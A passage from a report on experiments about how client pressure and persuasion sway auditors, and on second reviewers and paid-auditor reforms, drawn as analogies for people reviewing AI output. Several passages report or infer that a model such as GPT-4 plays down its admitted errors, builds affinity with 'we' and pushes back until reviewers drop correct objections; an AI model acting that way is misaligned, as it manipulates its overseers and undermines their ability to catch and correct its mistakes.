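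Church and colleagues also tested whether the relation depended on how much of an auditor's fee income came from the client, and found no overall evidence that it did. They suggest assigning more narcissistic auditors to clients that other auditors find hard to resist. Those companies would then have to accept longer disputes, including some in which management was right.

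## Experiments on how client arguments and pressure change auditors' judgments

Experimenters can give every auditor the same accounts and change only how the manager argues, how important the client is, or what the auditor has just done. If the groups then reach different judgments on average, something other than the accounts caused the difference. It usually doesn't show which group was right, because most of the cases depend on estimates.

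### Admitting a small fault

Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many American auditors also have to report on whether a company's internal controls work. Chief financial officers often lose their jobs within six months of a bad report, so managers have a strong reason to argue that a control failure was unimportant. *Management Persuasion Tactics*, by Wolfe, Mauldin and Diaz, describes an experiment on two ways of arguing this. 106 senior auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms read a case about a manufacturer and rated two control failures. Some read a conversation in which the manager admitted a deficiency but called it inconsequential, and others read one in which the manager denied any deficiency. The failures were either breaches of computer security or breakdowns in checks that employees do by hand. In every case employees had ignored procedures, and the failure could have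 contributed to a more than trivial error.

For security breaches, auditors who read the admission found the manager's explanation more adequate, blamed management less and rated the deficiency as less significant than auditors who read the denial. For manual checks, their ratings did not depend on the tactic. Wolfe and colleagues had expected this difference. An admission builds trust because the manager accepts responsibility, but it also ties the manager to the failure, and they argue that this trade-off differs between the two kinds of failure.

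Every group in the experiment heard an admission or a denial, so the admission may have softened the ratings or the denial may have hardened them. A manager who accepts blame may be more likely to fix the control, so an admission can be evidence about next year's errors, but the auditors were rating a failure that had already happened.

GPT-4 also played down errors that it admitted to the consultants. Nobody measured how this affected their judgment. Admitting a small mistake may make a reviewer more lenient about a larger one, but that is an inference.

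### Who concedes first

Managers can also accept a whole correction in the hope of avoiding a bigger one. Messier, Robertson and Simon (2015), in *The effects of client management concessions and ingratiation attempts on auditors' trust*, found that when a manager conceded the first potential adjustment, auditors trusted the manager more and proposed smaller adjustments in total. Flattery slightly increased that trust. But the tactic did not make auditors more willing to propose a total that would let the manager meet analysts' profit forecast.

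Messier and Schmidt (2018), in *Offsetting Misstatements*, describe a similar result from a 2010 experiment by Hatfield, Houston and colleagues. The client first conceded a small, indisputable error, which affected the negotiation over a large error that depended on judgment. Hatfield and colleagues attribute this to reciprocity, meaning that people feel they owe something to someone who has just given way.

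Auditors can also use reciprocity. Sanchez, Agoglia and Hatfield (2007), in *The effect of auditors' use of a reciprocity-based strategy on auditor-client negotiations*, tested the tactic of openly waiving trivial errors. According to a summary by Hatfield and colleagues, client managers who saw the errors waived were more willing to record significant corrections that lowered profit, and were more satisfied with the auditor, than managers whose auditor had waived the errors privately.

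Hatfield and colleagues then studied the auditors' side in two computer-simulated negotiations. In the first, auditors had found eight errors of different sizes. They used the tactic most when the manager was a tough negotiator and the company was inviting other firms to bid for next year's audit. In the second, the experimenters decided whether the audit team had used the tactic, then asked auditors to settle a significant, subjective error. Auditors whose team had used it aimed for a larger correction, set a higher minimum and made tougher counter-offers. They also felt less resistance from the client, which seems to explain why they sought larger corrections.

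In an earlier draft, *The Effect of Client Characteristics on the Negotiation Tactics of Auditors*, Hatfield, Agoglia and Sanchez (2005) reported only the first negotiation. They found that almost the same corrections ended up in the accounts whether or not auditors had used the tactic, and concluded at the time that it made the process easier without making the accounts better. The later evidence covers what managers say they would record and what auditors demand from a simulated client, so it doesn't settle whether the tactic improves real accounts.

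The tactic can also make a waiver rate misleading. Suppose an auditor finds two errors of 1 million euros each and six of 20,000 euros each. If the auditor waives the six small errors and management corrects both large ones, the waiver rate is 75 percent and errors totaling 120,000 euros remain. If the auditor waives only one large error and management corrects the rest, the waiver rate is just 12.5 percent, but an error of 1 million euros remains.

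Reciprocity would probably work only in the model's favour. A reviewer might feel obliged to concede something after a model accepts several small corrections, but there is little reason to expect a model to fix a serious error because the reviewer let a trivial one stand. Both claims are inferences.

### From a preference to a defensible judgment

*Motivated reasoning* means weighing evidence so that it supports a conclusion one has a reason to want. Messier and Schmidt use the account of psychologist Ziva Kunda, who distinguished the goal of being accurate from the goal of reaching a particular conclusion. Auditors usually have both goals, because they need a good reputation and paying clients.

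Take the company from the start of the report, whose managers expect 3 million euros of customers' debts to go unpaid while the auditor's evidence supports 5 to 6 million. Motivated reasoning could lead the auditor to a smaller correction like this:

1. Management makes clear that it wants to keep the figure of 3 million. The auditor would like to keep the client and so has a reason to hope that a figure near 3 million is acceptable.
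2. The auditor looks for signs that the largest late payer will settle, and looks less hard for other customers in trouble.
3. The auditor gives the late payer's promise more weight than the same promise would get at a client that mattered less.
4. The auditor reads the rules on estimates generously and decides that any loss from 4 million upwards is reasonable. The proposed adjustment shrinks from 2 million to 1 million.
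5. The auditor considers whether these reasons would satisfy a colleague or an inspector. If they would not, the auditor has to go back to the larger correction.

An auditor can do all of this while sincerely trying to be fair. The need for a defensible reason also limits how far the auditor can go, so client pressure should matter most where the rules leave room for argument. Messier and Schmidt cite several experiments that fit this prediction. In one, Ng and Tan (2003) found that when accounting standards gave precise guidance, auditors were more likely to insist on correcting a small error that affected whether the client met its forecast.

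Kadous, Kennedy and Peecher (2003), in *The Effect of Quality Assessment and Directional Goal Commitment*, studied a regulation that has auditors assess the quality of a client's accounting. The rule was meant to stop auditors from siding with their clients by strengthening their wish to be accurate. But according to Messier and Schmidt, the assessment could make auditors more willing to accept aggressive accounting, which stretches the rules in the company's favour, because it prompted them to look for justifications. Auditors who were more committed to accepting the client's method were also more likely to judge it appropriate.

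Messier and Schmidt directly tested how vague rules affect auditors' judgments, using 143 qualified German auditors with an average of 14.5 years of experience. Each took the role of the partner in charge of a listed company's audit. The audit team had found two large errors in estimates that nearly cancelled out, either in the same account or in two different accounts. Under international standards, offsetting may be appropriate within one account but is discouraged for material errors in different accounts.

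Auditors in the pressure group learned that the company was one of their firm's largest clients and took up 25 percent of the partner's time. The chief financial officer and the chief accountant dismissed the errors as minor, and correcting both would cost the executives their bonus. In the comparison group, the client took up 5 percent of the partner's time and its managers did not oppose the corrections. A smaller follow-up kept the managers' objections but left out the client's importance. The table gives the share of auditors who insisted on correcting both errors in full:

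| | No pressure | Objections from an important client | Objections only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in different accounts | 95.7% (22 of 23) | 73.9% (17 of 23) | 81.3% (13 of 16) |
| Errors in the same account | 68.0% (17 of 25) | 68.0% (17 of 25) | 80.0% (12 of 15) |

Pressure made no difference when both errors were in one account. About a third of the auditors left something uncorrected either way, and they could cite the standards for it. Pressure did make a difference when the errors were in different accounts, though the gap was only five people. The participants themselves considered offsetting across accounts largely inconsistent with the standards, rating it 7.4 on a scale where 9 meant fully inconsistent. So the auditors who gave way in that case went against their profession's usual reading of the rules, which is the closest these experiments come to a harmful reversal.

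Pressured auditors were less likely to excuse a larger error. In another version of the case, the net error exceeded the limit for a single account. When the errors were in different accounts, 91.7 percent of pressured auditors in this version required enough correction to deny the executives their bonus, compared with 78.3 percent when the net error was small.

Experience did not protect auditors from pressure. Each additional year raised the odds of a full correction by 18 percent without pressure but lowered them by 15 percent with it. Over ten years, that would make the odds about five times as high without pressure and about a fifth as high with it. Partners also gave way more often than their juniors. Among pressured auditors who had errors in different accounts, 61.5 percent of partners denied the bonus, compared with 94.1 percent of the others. Messier and Schmidt had not predicted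 either result. Perhaps senior auditors have learned how much an important client is worth, or are better at finding a reason they can defend. In the follow-up without the important client, experience hardly changed how auditors responded to the managers' objections. That favours the first explanation, but only 31 auditors took part.

The follow-up is also the best guide to what might carry over to models, because a model can object as a client does, though it can't make up a quarter of a reviewer's workload. Objections alone seemed to lower the share of full corrections across accounts from 95.7 to 81.3 percent, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. A reviewer may have other reasons to want the output to be right, such as a deadline or a long queue, and the model's defence could then supply the justification that an auditor has to construct alone. This is an inference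 from the theory, and it suggests that pushback would do the most damage where the standard for acceptable work is vague.

### Open pressure and subtle pressure

Experiments disagree about whether it helps a client to state a demand openly. Koch and Salterio (2017), in *The Effects of Auditor Affinity for Client and Perceived Client Pressure*, found that explicit pressure led auditors to propose smaller adjustments. According to the Smith School of Business' *Auditor's Dilemma*, 144 German auditors with at least four years' experience of signing audit opinions judged a case with aggressive accounting. In the implicit version, managers asked them to consider the adjustments in light of the company's merger talks. In the explicit version, managers said any further changes should be waived, and they linked the auditor's future with the client to the success of the merger.

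Yet *Pressures on Audit Partner's Negotiation Strategy and Decision Making*, a 2015 conference abstract that appears to describe an early version of the same research, reports almost the opposite result. It found that auditors generally resisted more explicit pressure and were more likely to accept aggressive accounting when the pressure was subtle. A working paper from the same year, *Effects of Client Pressure and Audit Firm Management Control Systems* (Salterio and Koch, 2015), helps to explain the difference. In that study, auditors who *perceived* more pressure made larger adjustments, and adjustments were smaller when managers stressed the interests they shared with the auditor.

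The published article distinguishes the wording that the researchers chose from the pressure that auditors felt. The explicit wording lowered the adjustments that auditors proposed, but auditors who felt that the pressure was excessive proposed larger ones. Koch and Salterio think that these auditors saw a threat to their independence and pushed back. The researchers found the same pattern when they reanalysed an earlier American experiment.

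The evidence for this backlash is weaker than the evidence for the effect of the wording, because researchers can control which message an auditor reads but not how much pressure the auditor feels. An auditor who already plans to demand a large correction may expect a dispute and so report more pressure. It is safer to conclude that a plain demand can work, and that it may fail with auditors who take it as an insult. *The effects of performance based profit sharing schemes* suggests that the effect may also depend on how partners divide their profits.

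Auditors' memories of real disputes point to a smaller role for pressure. *Auditor-Client Disagreements and Independence* (2014) asked experienced auditors to recall disagreements with clients. The clients' pressure tactics did not appear to influence whether auditors made concessions, but they were associated with damage to the relationship. When auditors conceded nothing, the relationship usually stayed the same or became stronger. These recollections don't overturn the experiments, because people may prefer to remember standing firm, and clients may use pressure mainly after an auditor has already refused. But they suggest that auditors may overestimate the harm of refusing.

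An audit firm can put pressure on its auditors without the client doing anything. Sanaz Aghazadeh and Kris Hoang studied 85 auditors from large international firms in an experiment described by Freeman News' *CFO.com* (2015). The pressure was the kind that arises when a senior partner mentions that the client will fill in a satisfaction survey after the audit. Auditors under this pressure read a manager's confidence in the numbers as an attempt to persuade them. Noticing a persuasion attempt is evidently not enough to resist it. Ricci (2017), in *How Higher Performance on Client Service Affects Auditors’ Willingness to Challenge*, cites the study as evidence that auditors accept management's accounting more readily when their firm emphasises client satisfaction.

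Ricci's own experiment tested how auditors' belief that they have served a client well affects their willingness to challenge management. Auditors listed the services they would perform for a client, and Ricci varied the standard of comparison so that some thought they were doing well and others thought they were doing poorly. They then judged outdated inventory that management refused to write down. Among auditors led to think about their commitment to the client, those who believed their service was good challenged management less. Among auditors led to think about their progress towards satisfying the client, those who believed their service was good challenged management more, as though they had done enough for the client and could turn to the audit. The abstract of a later version, *How Better Client Service Performance Affects Auditors’ Willingness to Challenge*, reports more modestly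 that thinking about progress removed the harmful effect of good service but did not make auditors challenge management more.

A model can't take its business elsewhere, so it has no direct equivalent of a client's explicit threat. It can more easily imitate shared interests. GPT-4's use of "we" with the consultants could create some of the affinity that made auditors lenient, though this is an inference. A model that pressed too openly might provoke the same backlash as an overbearing manager.

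### Questions that junior auditors did not ask

Auditors in their early twenties, with a year or two of experience, gather much of an audit's evidence and have to question senior managers to get it. IFAC's *The Impact of the Social Mismatch* summarises a survey and an experiment by Bradley Bennett and Richard Hatfield (2013) on how this mismatch affects the auditors' work. Every junior auditor surveyed had met with a client who seemed to be getting annoyed by the interruption.

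Bennett and Hatfield recruited graduate students who had worked full-time in public accounting for at least one busy season. The students compared a company's records with its customers' replies about what they owed, and had to resolve the discrepancies. They could question the company's controller, the manager in charge of its accounting, played by an accounting professional. One group met a controller of about their own age and knowledge, and a second met an older, more expert one. The third group's controller was like the second's but also tried to undermine the students' confidence, for instance by calling a question "very simple and straightforward".

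Of the students with a controller like themselves, 83 percent went to ask for more evidence. Only 35 percent did so with an older, more expert controller, and it made no difference whether that controller was intimidating. The difference in age and knowledge was enough to deter students without any argument or pressure from the controller. The students who stayed away collected less evidence and reached worse conclusions.

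These students never got far enough to raise an objection, so they had none to give up after pushback. Parten reports in *When 'E' Stands for Error* that about half of the participants who lacked evidence they needed wrote up their work in a vague or inappropriate way. Their supervisors might not have noticed, because an audit file could then look complete, with no waived adjustment and no sign that a question had gone unasked.

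Email helped students ask the more expert controller for more evidence, and 69 percent did so when they could write instead of meeting in person. But the questions may get worse as they get easier to send. A later experiment, *Staff auditors' proclivity for computer-mediated communication with clients* (Bennett and Hatfield, 2018), found that auditors who used electronic messages requested more documents than those who met the client, but asked fewer questions, including fewer follow-up questions. Auditors who met the controller in person also became more sceptical when they saw signs that people associate with lying, such as little eye contact and delayed answers, which auditors who wrote messages could not see.

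In *The influence of communication medium on professional skepticism in auditor client interactions*, Hawkins (2025) found the reverse, that auditors were more sceptical by email than by chat, by video or in person. Scepticism can mean asking many questions or doubting the answers, and an auditor might do one without the other. Email may therefore encourage one kind of scepticism while discouraging another. It also gives clients time to prepare their answers. Clients surveyed in *Email versus In-Person Audit Inquiry* (2018) felt that they could word emailed answers more carefully to support the company's position, and they treated in-person requests as more important and urgent.

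The reluctance to bother an impatient expert should mostly disappear with a model, which shows no annoyance at a tenth question. Reviewers might still defer to a model's greater knowledge, since people in the experiment on consistently wrong assistants rated AI advisers as more reliable than human ones. That experiment did not test whether reviewers ask a more knowledgeable model fewer questions, so this too is an inference. Chat also has the disadvantages of email without the delay. The model's written answers are fluent from the start, and the reviewer can't hear hesitation or tone of voice.

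### After reporting one problem

People sometimes feel free to behave worse after doing something good, an effect psychologists call *moral licensing*. In *The Unintended Consequences of Material Weakness Reporting*, Bauer, Bucaro and Estep (2020) tested whether auditors who have reported one problem are more willing to let another pass. The first problem was a material weakness, a flaw in internal controls serious enough to let a material error through. Reporting it warns investors, so auditors may feel they have done their duty.

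Bauer and colleagues gave 89 senior auditors from two of the largest firms a case about a furniture manufacturer. Some were told that they and their team had decided to report a material weakness, and the rest were told that they had found none. All of them considered old inventory on the books at $100.8 million. The team's evidence supported writing off up to $75.6 million, leaving $25.2 million. The chief financial officer thought a write-off of $39.8 million, leaving $61 million, was enough because the president would probably approve spending to renew sales contracts or rework the goods. The materiality limit was only $2 million. Each auditor gave the smallest write-off they would accept, and the researchers used it to calculate the highest inventory value the auditor would allow.

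They repeated the experiment with 118 auditors at the level of manager or above. Some of these first completed a short exercise in which they listed three reasons for maintaining audit quality or three ways of doing it. The table gives the average highest acceptable value:

| | No weakness reported | Weakness reported |
|---|---|---|
| Senior auditors | $32.0 million | $41.3 million |
| Managers and above, no exercise | $36.0 million | $47.8 million |
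| Managers and above, after the exercise | $47.9 million | $36.0 million |

Senior auditors who had reported a weakness allowed $9.3 million more, over four times the materiality limit. Auditors should be more suspicious of a company with weak controls, so the change went in the wrong direction. The gap was similar among the managers, but with only 20 people in each group it was marginally significant.

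The auditors' other answers fit the theory. Those told they had reported a weakness felt more strongly that they had shown their objectivity and warned investors. Auditors who felt this way tended to see the chief financial officer's figure as more legitimate and to accept a higher value. Bauer and colleagues found no support for the idea that the auditors were giving the client a favourable figure to make up for the bad report. However, the auditors only read that they had reported a weakness, and someone who has argued with a client for weeks to get one into the report might feel more entitled to relax, or more suspicious.

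Other evidence on licensing is mixed. Bauer and colleagues describe an experiment by Griffin (2014), in which auditors were less likely to require a correction to an uncertain estimate when the client had disclosed more about the uncertainty. The disclosure may have made the auditors feel licensed to be lenient, or they may have reasoned that readers could now judge the estimate for themselves. In an experiment by Luippold and colleagues (2015), by contrast, managers steered auditors towards one area of the accounts, and auditors who found errors there became more likely to spot manipulation elsewhere. Bauer and colleagues suggest that licensing depends on having visibly done one's duty, and these auditors had not reported the errors to the public.

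The exercise on audit quality removed the licensing effect among auditors who had reported a weakness. But those who had reported none then allowed almost $12 million more, which cancelled the benefit across the whole group. The increase was not quite significant, and the researchers had not predicted it. They tentatively suggest that thinking about a goal makes people consistent, so auditors who had raised no concern the first time raised fewer the second time. They propose using such an exercise only after an auditor has decided to report a weakness.

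Licensing depends on what the reviewer has just done rather than on who prepared the work, so it could plausibly occur with a model as well. For example, a reviewer who has attached a warning about poor sourcing to a model's market report might then accept a doubtful sales forecast in it after the model defends the figure. If licensing does occur with models, a reminder about quality at the start of every review could make reviewers stricter with outputs they have already flagged and more lenient with those they have not.

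## Second reviewers and separated roles inside audit firms

Most of the auditors in these experiments worked alone when they judged the client's case. In a real audit, other people in the firm can still question a concession before the client publishes its accounts, and some of them have not heard the client's arguments.

### How a firm divides the work

Junior auditors and their managers gather the evidence. The engagement partner, who leads the audit, settles disputes with the client. A partner from outside the team then checks the main judgments before the firm signs its report. This check is a *concurring partner review*, which US standards now call an engagement quality review. Large firms also have a central technical unit, often called the national office, which advises on hard accounting questions.

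Under the rules, responsibility is divided less neatly than the work. Beyer, Draeger and Rapley (2020) point out in *Audit Engagement Review* that the PCAOB makes the engagement partner responsible for the whole audit but also requires every team member to raise significant disagreements. A junior auditor who thinks the partner has given in too easily therefore has a duty to speak up, though probably to someone with much more power.

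Several layers of review don't guarantee a careful one. Beyer and colleagues searched 1,875 published audit reports for mistakes such as wrong dates, misspellings and missing wording. People at several levels check these reports, so even a mistake that is harmless in itself, like a wrong date, suggests that several people approved a page without reading it closely. Mistakes were more common when the team had finished close to the filing deadline. Companies whose audit reports contained mistakes were also more likely to make small corrections to that year's accounts later, but not more likely to restate them.

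An expert's objection also offers little protection if the person under pressure from the client can set it aside. *The Effect of Auditors' Communication of the Professional Practice Department Involvement* (MacTavish, 2013) quotes a 2002 press report that Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, let regional partners overrule the experts at headquarters, unlike the other large firms. Deloitte's policy that year barred partners from departing from the technical unit's conclusion. Practice may be looser than policy, since technical staff at several firms told the researchers Ng and Shankar that they generally left the final decision to the engagement partner.

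### A strict reviewer and a contentious client

Ramsay, Bergner and Peffer (2015), in *Concession, Contention, and Accountability in Auditor-Client Negotiations*, tested whether the prospect of a concurring review changes how experienced auditors respond to a client's tactics. Psychological theories offered conflicting predictions about whether auditors would fight back or give in when a client was contentious. Contentious tactics made the auditors more likely to waive material adjustments, but conciliatory tactics did not. Drawing the auditors' attention to a strict concurring partner review reduced this tendency to give in to contentious clients.

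Ramsay and colleagues suggest that level-of-aspiration theory may explain why auditors gave in. In this theory, negotiators aim for a target and lower it when a tough opponent makes it look out of reach. A client who rejects every correction lowers the auditor's expectations until waiving the corrections looks like a realistic settlement. A strict review would limit how far the auditor lowers the target, because the auditor also has to satisfy the reviewer.

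Because the waived adjustments were material, the review probably prevented more harmful reversals than beneficial ones. However, the experiment varied how prominent the review was in the auditors' minds, so a review that auditors know about but rarely think about may prevent fewer reversals.

The result for conciliatory clients seems to conflict with the experiment in which a manager's first concession led auditors to propose smaller corrections, but the two experiments measured different decisions. A concession might persuade an auditor to reduce a correction but not to drop it.

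### Justifying a decision to someone else

A concurring partner has not sat through the client's arguments, so the engagement partner needs reasons that are convincing in writing. If a company's largest overdue customer promises to pay in March and the auditor waives a 2 million euro adjustment because of this promise, a strict reviewer will ask for evidence that the customer can pay. The finance chief's confidence and the length of the meeting with the client are not such evidence.

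A second person helps only if they want the right answer. The Smith School of Business reports that in Koch and Salterio's experiment, pressure from the auditors' own firm also reduced their scrutiny of aggressive accounting. An auditor may look for reasons to settle a dispute if they have to explain it to a superior who is worried about losing the client.

A firm can hold its auditors accountable for the outcome or for the process. *Outcome accountability* means judging a decision by whether it turned out to be right. That depends partly on luck, since the late payer might settle after a careless waiver or be bankrupted by a fire after a careful one. *Process accountability* means judging how the auditor reached the decision, including whether they checked the customer's finances and recorded why the promise changed the estimate. A concurring partner usually has to judge the process, because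 nobody yet knows whether the customer will pay. Auditors judged this way may learn to produce tidy files without making sound judgments.

Strictness has another cost. If the second reviewer questions only the objections that an auditor dropped, the safest course is to drop none, including the mistaken ones. In the first example of reversal rates, a reviewer dropped 30 percent of correct objections and 50 percent of mistaken ones. Suppose a strict second review halves both rates:

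| Share of objections that are correct | Correct final judgments before | Correct final judgments after |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 64% | 67% |
| 33% | 57% | 45% |

The same review helps people whose objections are usually right but harms those who are usually wrong, so a second reviewer should also question some of the objections that the first one kept.

### Telling the client about the technical unit

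An audit firm's technical unit can strengthen an auditor's position without the client's knowledge. MacTavish describes an experiment by Ng and Shankar (2010) in which auditors had to assess the quality of a client's accounting method, which can prompt them to look for justifications. The auditors were less likely to agree with the client when the technical unit explicitly recommended another method, but the unit had no significant effect when it made no explicit recommendation. Perhaps a list of acceptable options leaves the auditor free to choose the one the client prefers.

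Clients often don't know the unit is involved. MacTavish also describes surveys about past negotiations, in which audit partners reported that technical staff took part every time, while finance chiefs knew of it only half the time. Partners can choose whether to mention the unit, and some may hope its authority will persuade the client.

MacTavish (2018), in *Audit negotiations*, tested this on 169 chief financial officers and other senior finance officers. They read about a correction the auditor wanted at year-end. In one version, the audit partner gave reasons for the correction but did not mention the unit. In another, the partner added that the unit agreed, and in a third, that the unit had the final say. The partner was either hands-off and mainly checked compliance, or a more assertive expert adviser.

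Presenting the unit as the final authority, rather than as a colleague who agreed, made finance officers more willing to record the correction when the partner was hands-off, but less willing when the partner was an expert adviser. MacTavish had predicted this in the dissertation, reasoning that a client already facing an assertive auditor may rebel against another aggressive tactic, while the same message from an easygoing auditor may signal that the issue is serious. Presenting the unit as the final authority also made the officers less satisfied with the partner.

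The participants were about 3 percent of the 5,332 people invited, and they stated what they would do in an imagined case. But another experiment also suggests that invoking a second reviewer is a weak way to persuade a client. Journal of Accountancy's *Highlights of audit research* (2012) describes an experiment in which Perreault and Kida asked 147 executives to play a company controller whose auditor had told them to increase the estimated cost of warranties. The most effective argument was that other companies handled the issue in the auditor's way. Warning of a quality-control review won smaller concessions. MacTavish notes that the participants expected a technical expert's opinion to be the most persuasive argument, but it did not do measurably better than any of the others.

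Executives also conceded less when the auditor was contentious, whereas the auditors in Ramsay and colleagues' study granted more waivers to contentious clients. This may be because auditors worry more about losing a client than clients worry about losing an auditor.

The finance officers' resentment matters less for AI review, because a reviewer can reject a model's output without the model's agreement. The second reviewer's effect on the first is more likely to apply to AI review too.

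### Relationship partners

Some firms assign a second partner, alongside the engagement partner, to look after the relationship with a client. *The Influence of "Relationship" Partners on Client Managers' Negotiation Positions* describes these second partners as liaisons who make no decisions, which lets the engagement partner concentrate on the accounts.

In *The influence of relationship partners on client managers' negotiation positions*, Bennett, Agoglia and Dodgson (2021) tested how financial executives respond when a relationship partner intervenes in their negotiations with an auditor. Without a relationship partner, the executives conceded less at a stalemate that hurt both sides than earlier in the talks. At the stalemate, some kinds of intervention preserved the executives' trust in the audit firm and moved them towards the auditor's position.

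The experiment measured only what the client's side would accept. A partner whose job is to keep the client happy might also urge the engagement partner to settle, which would add pressure from inside the firm.

### Rotating the auditor

Rotation gives an auditor another kind of second reviewer, the successor who takes over the client. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (2014) used records of audit adjustments in China, where partners must hand over their clients after a fixed period. Adjustments were more frequent in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. CUHK Business School reports that the data covered 6,341 company-years from 2006 to 2010. It quotes co-author Zhang's explanation that departing partners want to clean up the accounts before a colleague sees them.

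In a departing partner's last year, the partner and the client still know each other as well as ever, so a fresh perspective can't explain the extra adjustments. Partners could be making them because they expect their work to be checked, or because they have less to lose by annoying the client. ACCA (2018), the accountants' professional body, reports no evidence that successors reversed the last-year adjustments. That makes it less likely that departing partners were being overcautious, although a successor might also leave an unnecessary correction alone.

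The benefit may not last if the old partner comes back. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* studied Chinese partners who could return to a client after two years away. Clients that had faced larger adjustments just before the two years ended were more likely to get their old partner back, and returning partners tended to treat former clients more favourably. On rotation in general, some researchers have found lower audit quality after a partner rotates, while others have found no change.

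The European Union also requires listed companies and other public-interest entities to change their whole audit firm, normally after ten years. In *Essays on Experimental Audit Research*, van Elten (2018) tested one argument for the rule, that auditors who know their clients well become too lenient. In a laboratory game, 240 students played investors, managers and auditors over several rounds. The investor put in money, and the manager proposed how much to return. The auditor could send the manager a message and then approve or reject the manager's final offer.

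In a game played by students, investors were best protected when the same auditor stayed. Auditors who stayed had a closer relationship with the manager, looked more for solutions that served both sides, and were more willing to reject the result. The advantage disappeared when the auditor had too little power over the manager. The students had no careers or fees at stake, but the results suggest that a closer relationship doesn't always make an auditor weaker.

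The two findings are compatible because Chinese partners expected a colleague to inherit the client's file, while the game mainly tested how familiarity affects negotiation. For AI review, this suggests keeping reviewers who know a model's usual mistakes and having someone else check their decisions, though no one has shown that findings about auditors apply to people reviewing AI output.

### What the second reviewer sees first

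A second reviewer can be independent of the client and still depend on the first reviewer's thinking. *Framing Effects and Output Interference in a Concurring Partner Review Context* (Johnstone, Biggs and Bedard, 1996) describes three versions of the concurring partner's role. A consultative reviewer discusses major decisions with the engagement partner throughout the audit. An advisory reviewer examines the hardest judgments more independently. An investigative reviewer takes no part in the audit and only checks the result. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has treated this last relationship as almost adversarial, and it has sanctioned concurring partners who relied on conversations with the engagement partner or did not examine the audit files in detail.

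Johnstone and colleagues point out a weakness in the investigative version, though it seems the safest. The investigator starts from a decision the engagement partner has already made, and knowing one plausible answer makes it harder to think of others. Psychologists call this *output interference*. In an experiment by Church and Schneider (1993), auditors looked for the cause of an unexpected change in a company's profit margin. Those who had heard a superior suggest a cause related to sales, for example, came up with fewer other sales-related causes.

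A consultative reviewer can avoid the problem if the engagement partner presents only the facts until the reviewer has formed an opinion. So a colleague who works closely with the audit team may think more independently than an outsider who starts from the team's conclusion. Johnstone and colleagues proposed this as a research question and did not establish how strongly it affects experienced partners. Starting from the team's conclusion does save time when that conclusion is right.

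### A matching arrangement for AI review

An organisation could divide the review of a model's work in a similar way. One person would question the model and record each objection before reading the model's reply. Another person, who had not taken part in the conversation, would give final approval. The approver would form a view from the disputed output, the original objection and the relevant source documents before reading the model's defence and learning whether the first reviewer had backed down.

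In the sales report example, the approver would see both years' revenue, the model's growth rate and the objection to it, and could settle the matter in a minute, before reading the model's reasons for its figure. If the approver received only the finished report and a note that the reviewer was satisfied, they would have no sign that anyone had disputed the figure.

How much an approver helps depends on how well they separate good objections from bad ones. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges who faced an opposing adviser dropped 71 correct answers and 62 wrong ones, and ended up right in 59 percent of disputes. If an approver had reviewed those 133 reversals and restored 60 percent of the correct answers but only 30 percent of the wrong ones, accuracy would have risen to about 70 percent. Restoring half of each would have raised it only to 61 percent.

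The approver would also need the authority to reject the output and enough time to read the evidence. Even then, the first reviewer might become less careful, expecting the approver to catch any errors they miss. An organisation could limit this risk by asking reviewers to give a reason for every objection they drop, which would make them accountable for how they decided even when the right answer is unknown.

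None of the experiments with AI models described so far tested this division of roles. The consultants, the COVID-19 judges and the quiz takers all questioned the model and made the decision themselves. The closest evidence is the finding by Ramsay and colleagues that a strict second review can help auditors resist a contentious client. It doesn't show whether such a review would help a reviewer resist a polite model with a long list of facts.

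## Who pays the reviewer and who checks the reviewer

A partner who reviews a colleague's audit still works for a firm that the client pays. The clearest test of changing this arrangement is a two-year field experiment on environmental audits in India. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, which stopped audited companies from choosing and paying their own auditors.

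### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required industrial plants that could pollute heavily to send the state regulator a yearly environmental audit. Under the usual system, each plant hires an auditor, who is supposed to visit in three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and report the readings. The rules already barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and let the regulator ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the experiment, so many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

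The experiment covered 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. Such a *backcheck* is an independent repeat of a sample of a reviewer's checks, used to score the reviewer.
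- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 7 percent of plants over the legal limit, while the colleges found 59 percent. The auditors had put 73 percent of plants at 75 to 100 percent of the limit, while the colleges found 19 percent in that range.

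Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported readings within the limit 28.8 percentage points more often than the colleges did. The new system cut this gap by 23.4 points, or 81 percent. Auditors under the new system still reported too many particle readings just below the limit, so some false reporting continued.

Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The difference therefore did not arise simply because the new system attracted more honest auditors.

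About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.211 standard deviations. For one common measure of water pollution, that would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. Yet the share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The average fall also depends on a few extreme readings, and capping the top 1 percent reduces it to 0.114 standard deviations.

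More frequent checks on the plants themselves achieved less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) also reports preliminary results from a parallel experiment in which government inspectors visited some plants about four times a year instead of twice. The inspectors cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers think this was because an inspection is still several steps away from a penalty. Similarly, a reviewer's correct objection to a model's report is of little use if nobody with authority acts on it.

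### What each part of the system contributed

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and backchecks together, and had too few plants to test each one separately. The 81 percent reduction is therefore an effect of the whole package. An organisation that copied only the backchecks could not count on the same result.

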